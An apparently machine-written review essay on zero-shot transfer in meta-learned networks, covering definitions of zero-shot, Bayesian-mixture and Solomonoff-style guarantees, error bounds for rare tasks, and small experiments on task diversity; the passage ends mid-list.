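# Zero-shot transfer of meta-learned neural policies to unseen symbolic tasks: the evidence and its limits

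## What it means to transfer zero-shot to an unseen symbolic task

Meta-learning trains a neural network on many different tasks so that it can handle new ones. An ordinary network trained to sort numbers in ascending order has that single rule fixed in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A meta-learned network trains on thousands or even millions of tasks, each with its own rule, and has to infer from its input which rule applies. To test zero-shot transfer, researchers freeze the weights and measure how well the network performs a task from outside the training set.

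Symbolic tasks consist of discrete symbols and exact rules. Examples include sorting a list, parsing an invented grammar, doing arithmetic modulo 7 and solving a logic puzzle. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe two properties that people have long associated with symbolic systems. Compositionality is the capacity to combine known parts in new ways, so someone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Productivity is the capacity to generate new structures, in principle without limit. Both properties concern new cases, which is why symbolic tasks suit the study of transfer. A short program can also generate millions of these tasks and check every answer exactly.

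### The training loop

A task is one problem with its own hidden rule or goal. A task family is the set of tasks that one generator can produce by varying its settings. Suppose a generator invents sorting tasks, and its settings are an ordering rule (ascending, descending and so on) and a list length. Meta-training then runs like this:

1. The generator draws a task, for instance "descending, five numbers".
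2. The network receives a few solved examples in its input, each a list next to its sorted version. These are the support examples. In a game-like task the network acts instead, and its input records what its actions bring about.
3. The network gets a fresh list and produces an answer.
4. The training program scores the answer and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have scored better.
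5. The program clears the network's working memory, and the generator draws another task.

After many rounds of training, the researchers freeze the weights and repeat the procedure on test tasks. They are testing the policy, which maps all the input the network has received so far to its next output or action. This mapping stays the same throughout the test, but behaviour can still change because the input grows with every example or attempt.

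Because the ordering rule keeps changing, no single rule stored in the weights would score well across rounds, so training favours weights that extract the rule from the examples. Early designs also blocked shortcuts. Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, gave their network each item's label one step after the item. As *A Systematic Review of Few-Shot Learning in Medical Imaging* (2023) explains, this stopped the network from copying a label to its output, so it had to store the pair and retrieve the label when the item appeared again. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, applied a similar idea to agents that learn from reward. Their network keeps its memory across several episodes (attempts) at one task and loses it when the next task begins. Different tasks call for different strategies, so the agent has to use that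 memory to infer which task it is in, much as a Bayesian reasoner updates a prior.

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the adaptation within a task the inner loop and the weight updates the outer loop. The outer loop tries to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{\tau\in D_{K:H}}G(\tau)\Big]\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, M is a task drawn from the training distribution p(M), D is the record of the H episodes spent in that task, and G(τ) is the discounted reward collected in episode τ. Only episodes from number K onward count towards the agent's score, where K is the "shot", the number of unscored practice episodes. With K = 0, the agent's first episode counts.

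### Two meanings of zero-shot

"Zero-shot" can mean without weight updates or without examples, and the literature uses it both ways. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) pointed out this ambiguity in a footnote to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. People had used "zero-shot transfer" for language models whose weights stayed fixed, although the input often contained worked demonstrations. Brown, Mann and colleagues therefore used "zero-shot" only when the model receives just an instruction in plain language, "one-shot" when it also receives one demonstration, and "few-shot" when it receives as many demonstrations as fit in the input, typically 10 to 100. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, all with the same weights.

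Context can make a far larger difference. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests a network that predicts how a small grid world will change. The network was trained on one mechanism at a time, then tested on pairs of mechanisms it had never seen together. On the same queries, it predicted 31.6% of outcomes correctly with no context in the input and 69.3% with a context size of 256. Both results are zero-shot if the term means no weight updates, but only the first is if it means no examples. It is least confusing to use zero-shot to mean fixed weights and to state each time what the input contained.

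It also matters whether a network is told the task or shown it. An agent in multi-task reinforcement learning receives a true description of each task, so Beck and colleagues class its generalisation as always zero-shot, whereas a meta-learning agent has to identify the task from experience. Being told is usually easier, but only if the description is informative. If a new task is described only by the label "task 17", a network that never trained on that label cannot use it, while a network that sees examples may still find the rule. Learning from a task that is shown is usually called in-context learning, or in-context reinforcement learning if the input holds the agent's own history. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) sensibly requires the input to carry evidence that can improve later decisions, so a prompt alone does not qualify.

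Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights using data from the new task, typically thousands of labelled examples or more in the language-model work that Brown and colleagues describe. *Robotic Policy Adaptation via Weight-Space Meta-Learning* (2026) is a borderline case, in which a second network takes a new robot task as input and generates add-on weights for it in one pass. The paper calls the result zero-shot, and there is no training on the new task, but the weights do change, so it falls outside the frozen-weights sense. Two other uses of the term are even less relevant here. "Zero-shot reinforcement learning" requires a large dataset already labelled with the new task's rewards, and Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes it unsuited by design to zero-shot generalisation as usually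 understood. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to a model recalling where Mozart was born.

A model may also be recalling answers if its training data included the test tasks. Brown and colleagues searched for such overlap between GPT-3's web text and its benchmarks and found that it had little effect on most scores, though it may have inflated a few. They also left open whether the model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training data. Overlap is easier to control when tasks are generated, because a researcher can exclude chosen tasks from the generator, but an excluded task may still closely resemble those that remain.

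### Training contexts, test contexts and the gap between them

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide the formal setting that much of this work can share. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that observes a state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Their contextual version describes a whole collection of such problems at once:

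$$M=(S',A,O,R,T,C,\phi,p(s'\mid c),p(c))$$

S′ is the set of underlying states, A the actions and O the possible observations. R gives the rewards and T the rule by which states change. C is the set of contexts, and a context c is whatever picks out one problem from the collection: a random seed, an ID or a list of settings. The function φ determines what the agent observes, p(s′|c) is the distribution of starting states and p(c) the distribution of contexts. The context stays constant within an episode. (This "context" is the task's setting and has nothing to do with the "context" of in-context learning, which is the material in the network's input.)

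In the sorting example, c would be the ordering rule together with the list length. The definition doesn't specify whether the agent observes c, so it covers both agents that are told the rule and agents that must infer it. The researcher picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The policy may learn from the training contexts for a limited number of steps, and the aim is to maximize its expected return (total reward) on the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues allow no data from the test environments beforehand, but a policy with memory may adapt within the single evaluated episode. Their zero-shot setting is therefore stricter than the RL² setting, where an agent gets several episodes at the same task.

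The generalisation gap is the difference between the two returns:

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi)=R(\pi,M|_{C_{\mathrm{train}}})-R(\pi,M|_{C_{\mathrm{test}}})$$

A sorter that gets 98% right on its training contexts and 90% on the test contexts has a gap of 8 points. This gap can mislead, because a policy that answers at random will probably do equally badly on both sets and so have a gap of zero. An easy test set also shrinks the gap, and if the two sets use different rewards, the gap means little. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement.

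In meta-learning, the network also generalises within each task, from the support examples to a new query. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) compare the generalisation gap within training tasks with the gap within test tasks. If examples help a lot on the training tasks but hardly at all on other tasks from the same distribution, the network has overfitted to the training tasks, which they call meta-overfitting.

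### Degrees of novelty

All of these measures depend on how the researcher chose the test contexts. For a network trained on sorting, for example, "unseen" can mean very different things.

| What is new | Training contained | The test requires |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Five-number lists, ascending | Another five-number list, ascending |
| The size | Lists of up to five numbers | A list of fifty |
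| The rule | Ascending and descending order | Even numbers before odd ones |
| The combination | Sorting tasks and filtering tasks, separately | Drop every number below ten, then sort the rest |
| The family | Sorting and filtering | Colour a graph so that no two connected points match |

A new list under an old rule is strictly a new instance of a known task. The rows are only roughly in order, since a new ordering rule that closely resembles a trained one may be easier than an unfamiliar combination. Kirk and colleagues use "interpolation" for cases where every setting stays inside its trained range, and "extrapolation" for cases where at least one falls outside it, as with the fifty-number list. In "combinatorial interpolation", each setting takes a value seen in training, but the combination is new. Graph colouring fits none of these cases, because no setting of a sorting generator produces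 it. Testing that kind of transfer requires leaving an entire task family out of training.

Success in one row is weak evidence of success in the next. *Scaling to Adapt* found that context more than doubled accuracy on new combinations of known mechanisms. It also tested the model on an unseen rule, a gate that blocks horizontal movement. Overall accuracy again rose with context, but it fell on the queries where the gate should have blocked movement, and the model often predicted motion straight through it. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden the model's failure to learn the new rule.

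Nitschke and Talebi (2026), in *Hereditary Geometric Meta-RL*, offer a reason for such failures in agents with memory. These agents rely on similar tasks having similar solutions, so they typically generalise only near their training tasks and need those tasks packed densely across the whole space. In the paper's experiment, an agent had to walk to goals on a circle, and a common baseline method succeeded only near the goals it had practised. Symbolic rules, unlike points on a circle, often have no obvious distance between them, because reversing a single comparison in a sorting rule can change every answer.

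Published claims often confuse one row with another, partly because the phrase "unseen tasks" covers all five. *Robotic Policy Adaptation via Weight-Space Meta-Learning*, for example, specifies that its test and training tasks do not overlap, but a reshuffled list would also meet that condition. A common protocol trains on the full range of random seeds except for a few held-out ones. Kirk and colleagues judge that, beyond ruling out memorisation, this tests generalisation only "in a weak sense". *RepICL* (2026), which studies classification from a few examples across 59 datasets and 62 encoders (networks that turn text, images or sound into numbers), has a more informative design. It evaluates new datasets, new encoders, both at once and entirely new kinds of data separately, so a reader can see where transfer weakens.

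### From memory networks to pretrained models

The idea predates the current models. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (2001), Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell applied gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, to learning how to learn. Work picked up again around 2016 with the memory network of Santoro and colleagues and *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), which used the term "support set" for the labelled examples a network draws on.

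In the same year, Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. With 50 machines and 10 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 6.8, against 6.5 for the Gittins index, a classical method built for such problems. With 500 pulls it fell behind, collecting 438.9 against 463.7. The same architecture matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the training procedure was the bottleneck. The test machines' odds came from the same uniform distribution as in training, so the result belongs near the top of the table above, as transfer to new settings within the same family.

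Hoppmann and Scholz trace two lines of work from there. The first began with MAML, a method for finding starting weights that a few steps of gradient descent can adapt to a new task, so it relies on fine-tuning at test time. The second kept the weights fixed at test time and improved the agent's memory, first with explicit estimates of the agent's uncertainty about its task and later with transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. This second line led to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trained in a large generated world. GPT-3 acquired in-context learning differently, because its tasks were implicit in the text it learned to predict rather than designed by anyone.

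The supply of training tasks is still a constraint. Grigsby and colleagues observed in November 2026 that most meta-reinforcement learning still deals with toy problems whose variations are easy to generate, and that the Adaptive Agent, for which a team of developers repurposed a commercial game engine, is a rare exception. Environments are getting easier to produce, but good reward functions remain hard to design in large numbers. Symbolic tasks avoid much of that difficulty because the rule that defines a task can usually also be used to check the answers.

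## What theory guarantees when a network is trained on a distribution of tasks

Under ideal training, a network trained on sampled tasks learns to perform Bayesian inference about which task it faces. Most of the theory of zero-shot transfer rests on this result. It reduces the question of whether a network will cope with a new task to a question about one number, the task's prior weight w, which is the probability that the training generator gives to that task.

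### From log loss to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a network predicts a sequence one symbol at a time, such as a few-shot problem with the support examples followed by the query. At each step, the network outputs a probability for every possible next symbol, and its log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives 0 bits.

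Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what this loss does when the tasks keep changing, and Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a plain derivation. Write ν(x) for the probability that task ν produces the sequence x. The network never sees which task the generator drew, so the sequences it meets follow the weighted average of all the tasks:

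$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

The expected log loss of any predictor ρ on these sequences splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2\rho(x)\big]=H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, which depends only on the generator. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ is from ξ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ equals ξ. Training that drives the loss to its minimum therefore turns the network into ξ. The last step is to write out how ξ predicts the next symbol:

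$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\nu w_\nu(x_{<t})\,\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad w_\nu(x_{<t})=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x_{<t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior weight for each task, adjusts that weight by how well the task explains the symbols so far, and averages the tasks' predictions using the updated weights. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network, and the updating happens in its activations while its parameters stay frozen.

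For example, a generator might choose with equal probability among eight tasks, each of which repeats a different three-symbol pattern of 0s and 1s forever. On the sequence 011011…, the ideal predictor gives probability 1/2 to each of the first three symbols and loses 1 bit on each. Only one pattern then fits, so the predictor predicts every later symbol with certainty. The total loss is 3 bits, which is log₂ 8.

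The same accounting works for any task μ with positive weight. Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes the term w·μ(x), it can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\le-\log_2\mu(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

so the mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than a predictor that had the right task from the start. This is a total over the whole sequence, however long, so the average extra loss per symbol shrinks towards zero. Theorists often track squared error instead. At each step they take the difference between the true and the predicted probability of every symbol, square it, and add up the results. For the ideal mixture, the expected total is at most ln(1/w).

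An ideal learner needs little extra information to handle a more diverse set of tasks, because the number of bits needed to identify a task grows only logarithmically with the number of equally likely tasks. If a generator has 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely tasks, each has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ and takes at most 20 bits to identify, compared with 3 bits for eight tasks.

### Tasks with no prior weight

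When w is zero, log(1/w) is infinite and the guarantee disappears. In the toy example, this happens if the test sequence repeats the four-symbol pattern 0001. After three 0s, the ideal predictor is certain that the pattern is 000, so it assigns probability zero to a 1. When the 1 appears, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, and the next prediction is undefined. A real network would still output something, but the derivation does not determine what.

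A predictor can still do well on a task that has zero weight in the training distribution. In an example from Genewein and colleagues, the generator draws each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1. Any exact bias, such as 0.2, has probability zero, but the predictor handles it well because training includes biases arbitrarily close to it. Problems arise with tasks that require behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the mixture. Genewein and colleagues concede that these tasks may be hard to identify for a large language model, because nobody has an explicit description of its training distribution.

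The consequences can be measured in small systems. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on sequences with 64 symbols, where each symbol stood for a pair of values that followed independent random processes. They then shuffled the 64 labels, so the two values no longer evolved independently and the test source fell outside the training family. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior keeps fitting two independent processes, and its extra loss should settle at 2.237 bits per symbol on the more strongly patterned of the two sources they tested. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits per symbol. More context can't remove such a loss, because the training family doesn't include the correct explanation.

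Even when the training distribution covers the tasks, frozen weights can also limit how well a prefix adapts a network. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins with random biases, then searched for an input prefix to adapt them to a coin whose bias was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. No prefix achieved optimal performance, even when it could contain arbitrary vectors instead of real symbols. As evidence accumulates, the distribution over biases implied by the network's predictions narrows towards a single value, so a prefix can't easily keep two separate biases likely. Several methods that changed the weights did achieve optimal performance.

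### Giving weight to every computable task

One way to avoid zero weights is to include every task that a computer program could generate, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes Solomonoff induction as Bayesian inference over the inputs to a universal computer, where an input ℓ bits long has prior weight 2^(−ℓ). Short programs therefore get most of the weight. The term log₂(1/w) is then roughly the length of the shortest program for the task, which is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. For a rule that fits in a 200-bit program, the extra loss totals about 200 bits, however long the sequence is.

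No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without output. The guarantee also depends on the choice of universal computer, since a rule that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Young notes that a poor enough choice makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. Solomonoff induction also predicts single sequences and has no training phase. Young's hierarchical version learns from a dataset by keeping weights over many universal computers, and its average excess error goes to zero as the dataset grows. However, it still assumes unbounded computation and does not specify how to train a network.

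*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a fair objection to loose claims that networks "approximate" Solomonoff induction. The weights w come from the process that generates the training data, not from log loss, and so does any preference for simple programs. In the toy example, too, the predictor expects three-symbol patterns because someone wrote a generator that produces them.

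### A finite sample of training tasks

The derivation assumes an endless supply of fresh tasks. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, asks how many are enough. Baxter's learner draws n tasks from a fixed source Q, with m examples of each, and uses them to choose a hypothesis space, meaning a set of candidate solutions such as all the classifiers that share certain neural features. A good space contains an accurate solution for most tasks from Q. If m is also large enough, the required number of tasks is

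$$n\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,\mathcal{C}}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

where 𝒞 measures how varied the available spaces are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new tasks then exceeds the average training error by no more than ε, for whichever space the learner picks. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the lowest possible 𝒞 of 1, the formula asks for about 130,000 tasks. That is a sufficient number and probably far more than necessary, so the theorem is more useful for its conditions than for planning a training run.

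The main condition is that new tasks come from Q, the same distribution as the training tasks. The guarantee also covers only the average error across tasks. Baxter notes that performance can still be very bad on some tasks and uses Markov's inequality to limit how common they are. If the average error is 2%, at most 4% of tasks can have an error of 50% or more. The theorem does not strictly describe a frozen network, because Baxter's learner fits a solution to each new task, but the restriction to tasks from Q still applies to one.

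Even when new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, the best policy in training may not be the best policy on the new tasks. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so relying on the map is always the best policy in training. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking would have been the better policy.

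In their experiment, an agent guessed the label of a clothing image until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to give one fixed answer per image, and when that answer was wrong on a new image, it kept repeating it. If such an agent misjudged 10% of new images and an episode lasted 100 steps, its average loss would be 10 points. If it instead crossed off failed guesses, it would make at most nine mistakes on a misjudged image with ten possible labels, and its average loss would be at most 0.9. Both agents score the same on the training images, so training reward alone gives no reason to prefer the better one.

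Ghosh and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian argument much like the one for prediction. Limited training leaves many possible environments consistent with what the agent has seen, so in a new episode the agent is effectively acting in one drawn from these possibilities without knowing which. They call this problem the epistemic POMDP (a POMDP is a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state). The best policy for it generally needs memory, because the results of earlier actions help identify the environment. They prove that a policy that is optimal in one of the possible environments can do arbitrarily worse than this best policy.

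They also tested a partial remedy on Procgen, a set of generated video games, with 200 training levels per game. They trained four policies on overlapping subsets of the levels, penalised disagreement among them, and combined them so that an action stayed available if any one policy favoured it. The combination beat a standard method on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of the maze game, the standard method did worse on new mazes than it had before training. The games use images, so the numbers don't carry over to symbolic tasks, but the argument still applies. A network with memory will learn to test and discard hypotheses only if its training tasks require it, and it may not learn to do so from a small set of tasks that it can memorise.

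### Imperfect training and rare tasks

No real network reaches the minimum of its loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much of the Bayesian guarantee survives. They let η be the network's excess log loss in bits, summed over a whole sequence and averaged over the training distribution. In the notation above, D_KL(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η. For any task μ with prior weight w, the total squared error S then satisfies

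$$S(\mu,\rho)\le\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The constant in front is about 1.1. The first term is the familiar penalty for having to identify the task. The second term is new and grows in proportion to 1/w rather than log(1/w). With η = 0.01 bits, the two predictors compare as follows.

| Prior weight of the task | Bound for the ideal mixture | Bound for a network with η = 0.01 |
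|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 13.9 | 11,500 |

Imperfect training hardly matters for the common task, but the bound is nearly useless for the rarest one. The squared error in a single step can't exceed 2, so any predictor satisfies a bound of 11,500 on sequences shorter than roughly 5,800 steps.

A better proof could not do much better than the bad number, as Li and Teng show with what they call a rare-prefix construction. The toy generator can illustrate it. If its patterns are 20 symbols long, there are 2²⁰ equally likely tasks, and the first 20 symbols of any one pattern appear as a prefix about once in a million sequences. Suppose a predictor is ideal except that, after one such prefix, its next 10,485 predictions are coin flips. Each coin flip adds 1 bit of loss, but only one sequence in 2²⁰ is affected,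 so the total excess loss, averaged over the training distribution, is 10,485/2²⁰, or just under 0.01 bits. This predictor therefore meets the condition η = 0.01, although it accumulates a squared error of more than 5,200 on the chosen pattern. It is perfect on every other pattern. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many tasks allow damage of this order when the prior is Solomonoff's.

Li and Teng prove that if test tasks are drawn with the training weights, the expected squared error exceeds that of the ideal mixture by at most η ln 2, which is about 0.007 here. The sabotaged predictor stays within this bound because an error of 5,200 on one task in a million adds only about 0.005 to the average. A predictor can therefore earn an excellent benchmark score while failing completely on a rare task. A test of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks would have about a 0.1% chance of including the ruined pattern,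 and even then a single failure would barely change the score.

The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would produce it. A network that has learned to repeat whatever came 20 symbols earlier applies the same operation to every pattern, so it would be odd for it to fail on just one. The worst case seems more worrying for rare tasks that share little with common ones. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases because it takes into account only the task's weight, not how much the task resembles others.

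Between the average and the single task lies the case of a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. Suppose no task becomes more than C times likelier than it was in training. Li and Teng bound the average excess error, this time relative to an ideal mixture that uses the test weights, by

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2$$

With η = 0.01, the bound is about 0.9 for C = 2 and 8.9 for C = 100. If the entire test is on one task of weight 2⁻²⁰, C is 2²⁰ and the bound is about 7,900, which is somewhat tighter than the 11,500 above but still vacuous for about the first 4,000 steps.

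If a task family makes up 1% of training, then testing on that family alone corresponds to C = 100, even if each task within it is extremely rare. Developers can therefore improve the bound on average performance over an underrepresented family by raising the family's total share through targeted sampling or synthetic data. No finite C covers a held-out family, because its share is zero.

### Trained networks beside exact Bayesian predictors

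For some generators, researchers can compute the ideal predictor exactly and compare it with a trained network. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) credits Mikulik and colleagues (2020) with the first targeted comparison of this kind, and extends the method to sources that switch without warning partway through a sequence. Results since then mostly support the theory when networks are tested within the training distribution.

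Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias, then tested both on biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the transformer with the narrower prior was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors was 2.290 bits. The transformers had evidently learned the priors they were trained on, as well as how to predict from the number of heads.

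Structure that changes from sequence to sequence is harder to learn. In another of their tests, every sequence used a freshly drawn secret code that turned pairs of values into 16 labels, and the network had to work out which labels belonged together. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor's extra loss was 0.0378 bits per symbol. Eight-layer transformers with more training came close, at about 0.040. Two-layer transformers lost an extra 0.134 to 0.143, near the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pair structure. A network that is too small or undertrained may behave as if its prior were cruder than the one it trained on.

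The worked numbers use an η of 0.01 bits for a whole sequence, which is much smaller than the gaps in these experiments. Even a gap of 0.005 bits per symbol, which would be good here, adds up to about 5 bits over 1,024 symbols. With η = 5, Li and Teng's bound for a task of weight 1/8 rises from 3.4 to about 47, so even fairly common tasks have weak guarantees at realistic levels of training.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to get transfer from a broad prior. Feeding random bits to a universal computer and recording its output samples from Solomonoff's prior, so they generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. They used 64 million training sequences of 256 symbols each. Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks made larger errors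 on the output of longer programs, as expected if longer programs have lower prior weight.

Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the frozen networks on two sources absent from training. The first was a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, with solved examples in the input. Transformers transferred best, though Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as small. The second was a set of binary sequences in which the odds of the next symbol depend on a varying number of earlier ones. Here LSTMs, an older type of network with a running memory, transferred best. The baseline in both tests was a predictor that guesses uniformly at random, which is easy to beat. The results show that networks learn something reusable from random programs but fall well short of universal prediction. A likely reason is that useful programs have little prior weight. A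 random program could in principle reverse strings or print Shakespeare, but a generator will almost never produce one that does, and Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their prior need not favour tasks people care about. They prove that the program distribution can shift towards more interesting programs without losing universality, so the prior could be improved.

Their networks did much better when they were trained and tested on the same source. After training directly on the binary sequences, the largest transformer matched the exact Bayesian predictor.

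Commercial and open language models are harder to judge because nobody knows their prior. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, built a reference by enumerating all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a tiny computer. They showed language models a few inputs and outputs of a hidden program, or the start of its output, and compared the models' predicted probabilities with the exact Bayesian ones. Across 105 configurations, models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. Of the 46 configurations that exposed their probabilities, 45 were farther from the reference than a predictor that assumes random keystrokes. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the reference.

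This does not prove that language models reason badly. Ozelim and Zenil never told them which computer generated the data, so a model might update its beliefs perfectly from a different prior. The log(1/w) bound helps test this explanation. A Bayesian predictor that gives the true sequence a prior weight of w loses at most log₂(1/w) bits on it. In 86.7% of about 24,000 sequences, the models had already lost more than 10 bits. If they were Bayesian, they must have given those sequences a prior weight below 1/1,024. That is possible, but it makes a different prior a less plausible explanation.

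### Where the theorems stop

When Li and Teng extend their results to finite training data, they assume that training and test sequences have the same length, and they leave longer test sequences as an open problem. When Grau-Moya and colleagues lengthened their test sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, including those that had matched the exact predictor at the shorter length. LSTMs performed better. The Bayesian mixture is the same for transformers and LSTMs, so the difference must come from the architectures, which the derivation treats as interchangeable.

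The derivation also assumes that tasks are drawn fresh from a fixed generator and that the network can represent the mixture. Training on a finite pool of tasks complicates this, and some networks depart from the Bayesian solution for their pool as the number of tasks grows. The same derivation is used to justify training networks on synthetic data tables, but those networks should be judged on real tables, which no generator produced. Feder and Urbanke caution that even a close match between a network's outputs and a Bayesian predictor's does not establish that the network computes a posterior internally.

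The largest gap concerns combinations of familiar rules. A generator that produces sorting tasks and filtering tasks, but never tasks that combine them, gives zero weight to "filter, then sort", so the theory gives no reason to expect the ideal mixture to handle that task. A trained network might handle it if it has learned the two operations as separate parts that work together. A network that can do the task and one that can't can have the same training loss, so only experiments can tell them apart.

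## Small-scale experiments on how task diversity affects transfer

Researchers can tell such networks apart in small experiments, because they choose every training task and can often calculate the best possible answer to every test. Most of these experiments use simple mathematical families of tasks. Usually, a network trained on few tasks learns to recognise those tasks, while one trained on enough tasks learns a method that also works on new ones. The number needed depends on the network, the family and how the tasks are spread. Except where noted, the weights stay frozen on new tasks and the input contains support examples.

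### The threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) established this pattern with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. An input x is a list of eight random numbers, and its answer y is the weighted sum w·x plus noise. The network is given up to 15 inputs with their answers and predicts the answer to the next input. Raventós and colleagues drew M weight vectors from a normal distribution, trained a transformer on only those M tasks, and tested it on new vectors from the same distribution. They then compared its predictions with those of two known estimators.

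The memorising estimator is the best possible strategy if the M training tasks are the only ones that exist:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_{i} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_{j}(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2$$

Here i runs over the M training tasks and j over the support examples, σ² is the noise variance, and Eᵢ measures how badly task i fits the examples. The formula turns each Eᵢ into a weight and takes the weighted average of the tasks. This is the Bayesian mixture again, with a prior weight of 1/M on each training task and zero on every other task.

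The general estimator is ridge regression, which is optimal if any vector from the normal distribution may turn up:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

The rows of X are the support inputs, y contains their answers, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

An example with a single weight, w, shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, the new task is w = 5, and the first support example is x = 1, y = 5. With σ² = 0.25, the memorising estimator weights the two training tasks in proportion to e⁻³² and e⁻⁸. Its estimate is therefore very close to 3, and stays there with further examples of the new task. Ridge regression estimates 5/1.25 = 4 after one example and 50/10.25 ≈ 4.9 after ten identical ones.

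With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched that of the memorising estimator, so it did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by giving the networks more training on the same tasks. The extra training made predictions less like ridge regression just below the threshold and more like it above. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). At 2¹⁵ tasks, a standard training run included nearly 4,000 sequences from each task, so the network had plenty of opportunity to memorise them.

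This is awkward for the Bayesian account because the memorising estimator has the lowest possible training loss at every M, so ideal training would always produce it. The transformer solves new tasks only because its training falls short of that minimum. Raventós and colleagues tested whether it remembers the training tasks imprecisely, which would spread some prior weight onto their neighbours. They blurred the memorising estimator's tasks by whatever amount worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

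The threshold is not a fixed number:

- In a smaller transformer, with four layers instead of eight and half the width, it fell to between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making the small network deeper or wider raised it again, but widening the larger one had no effect.
- Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, though it also made performance worse.
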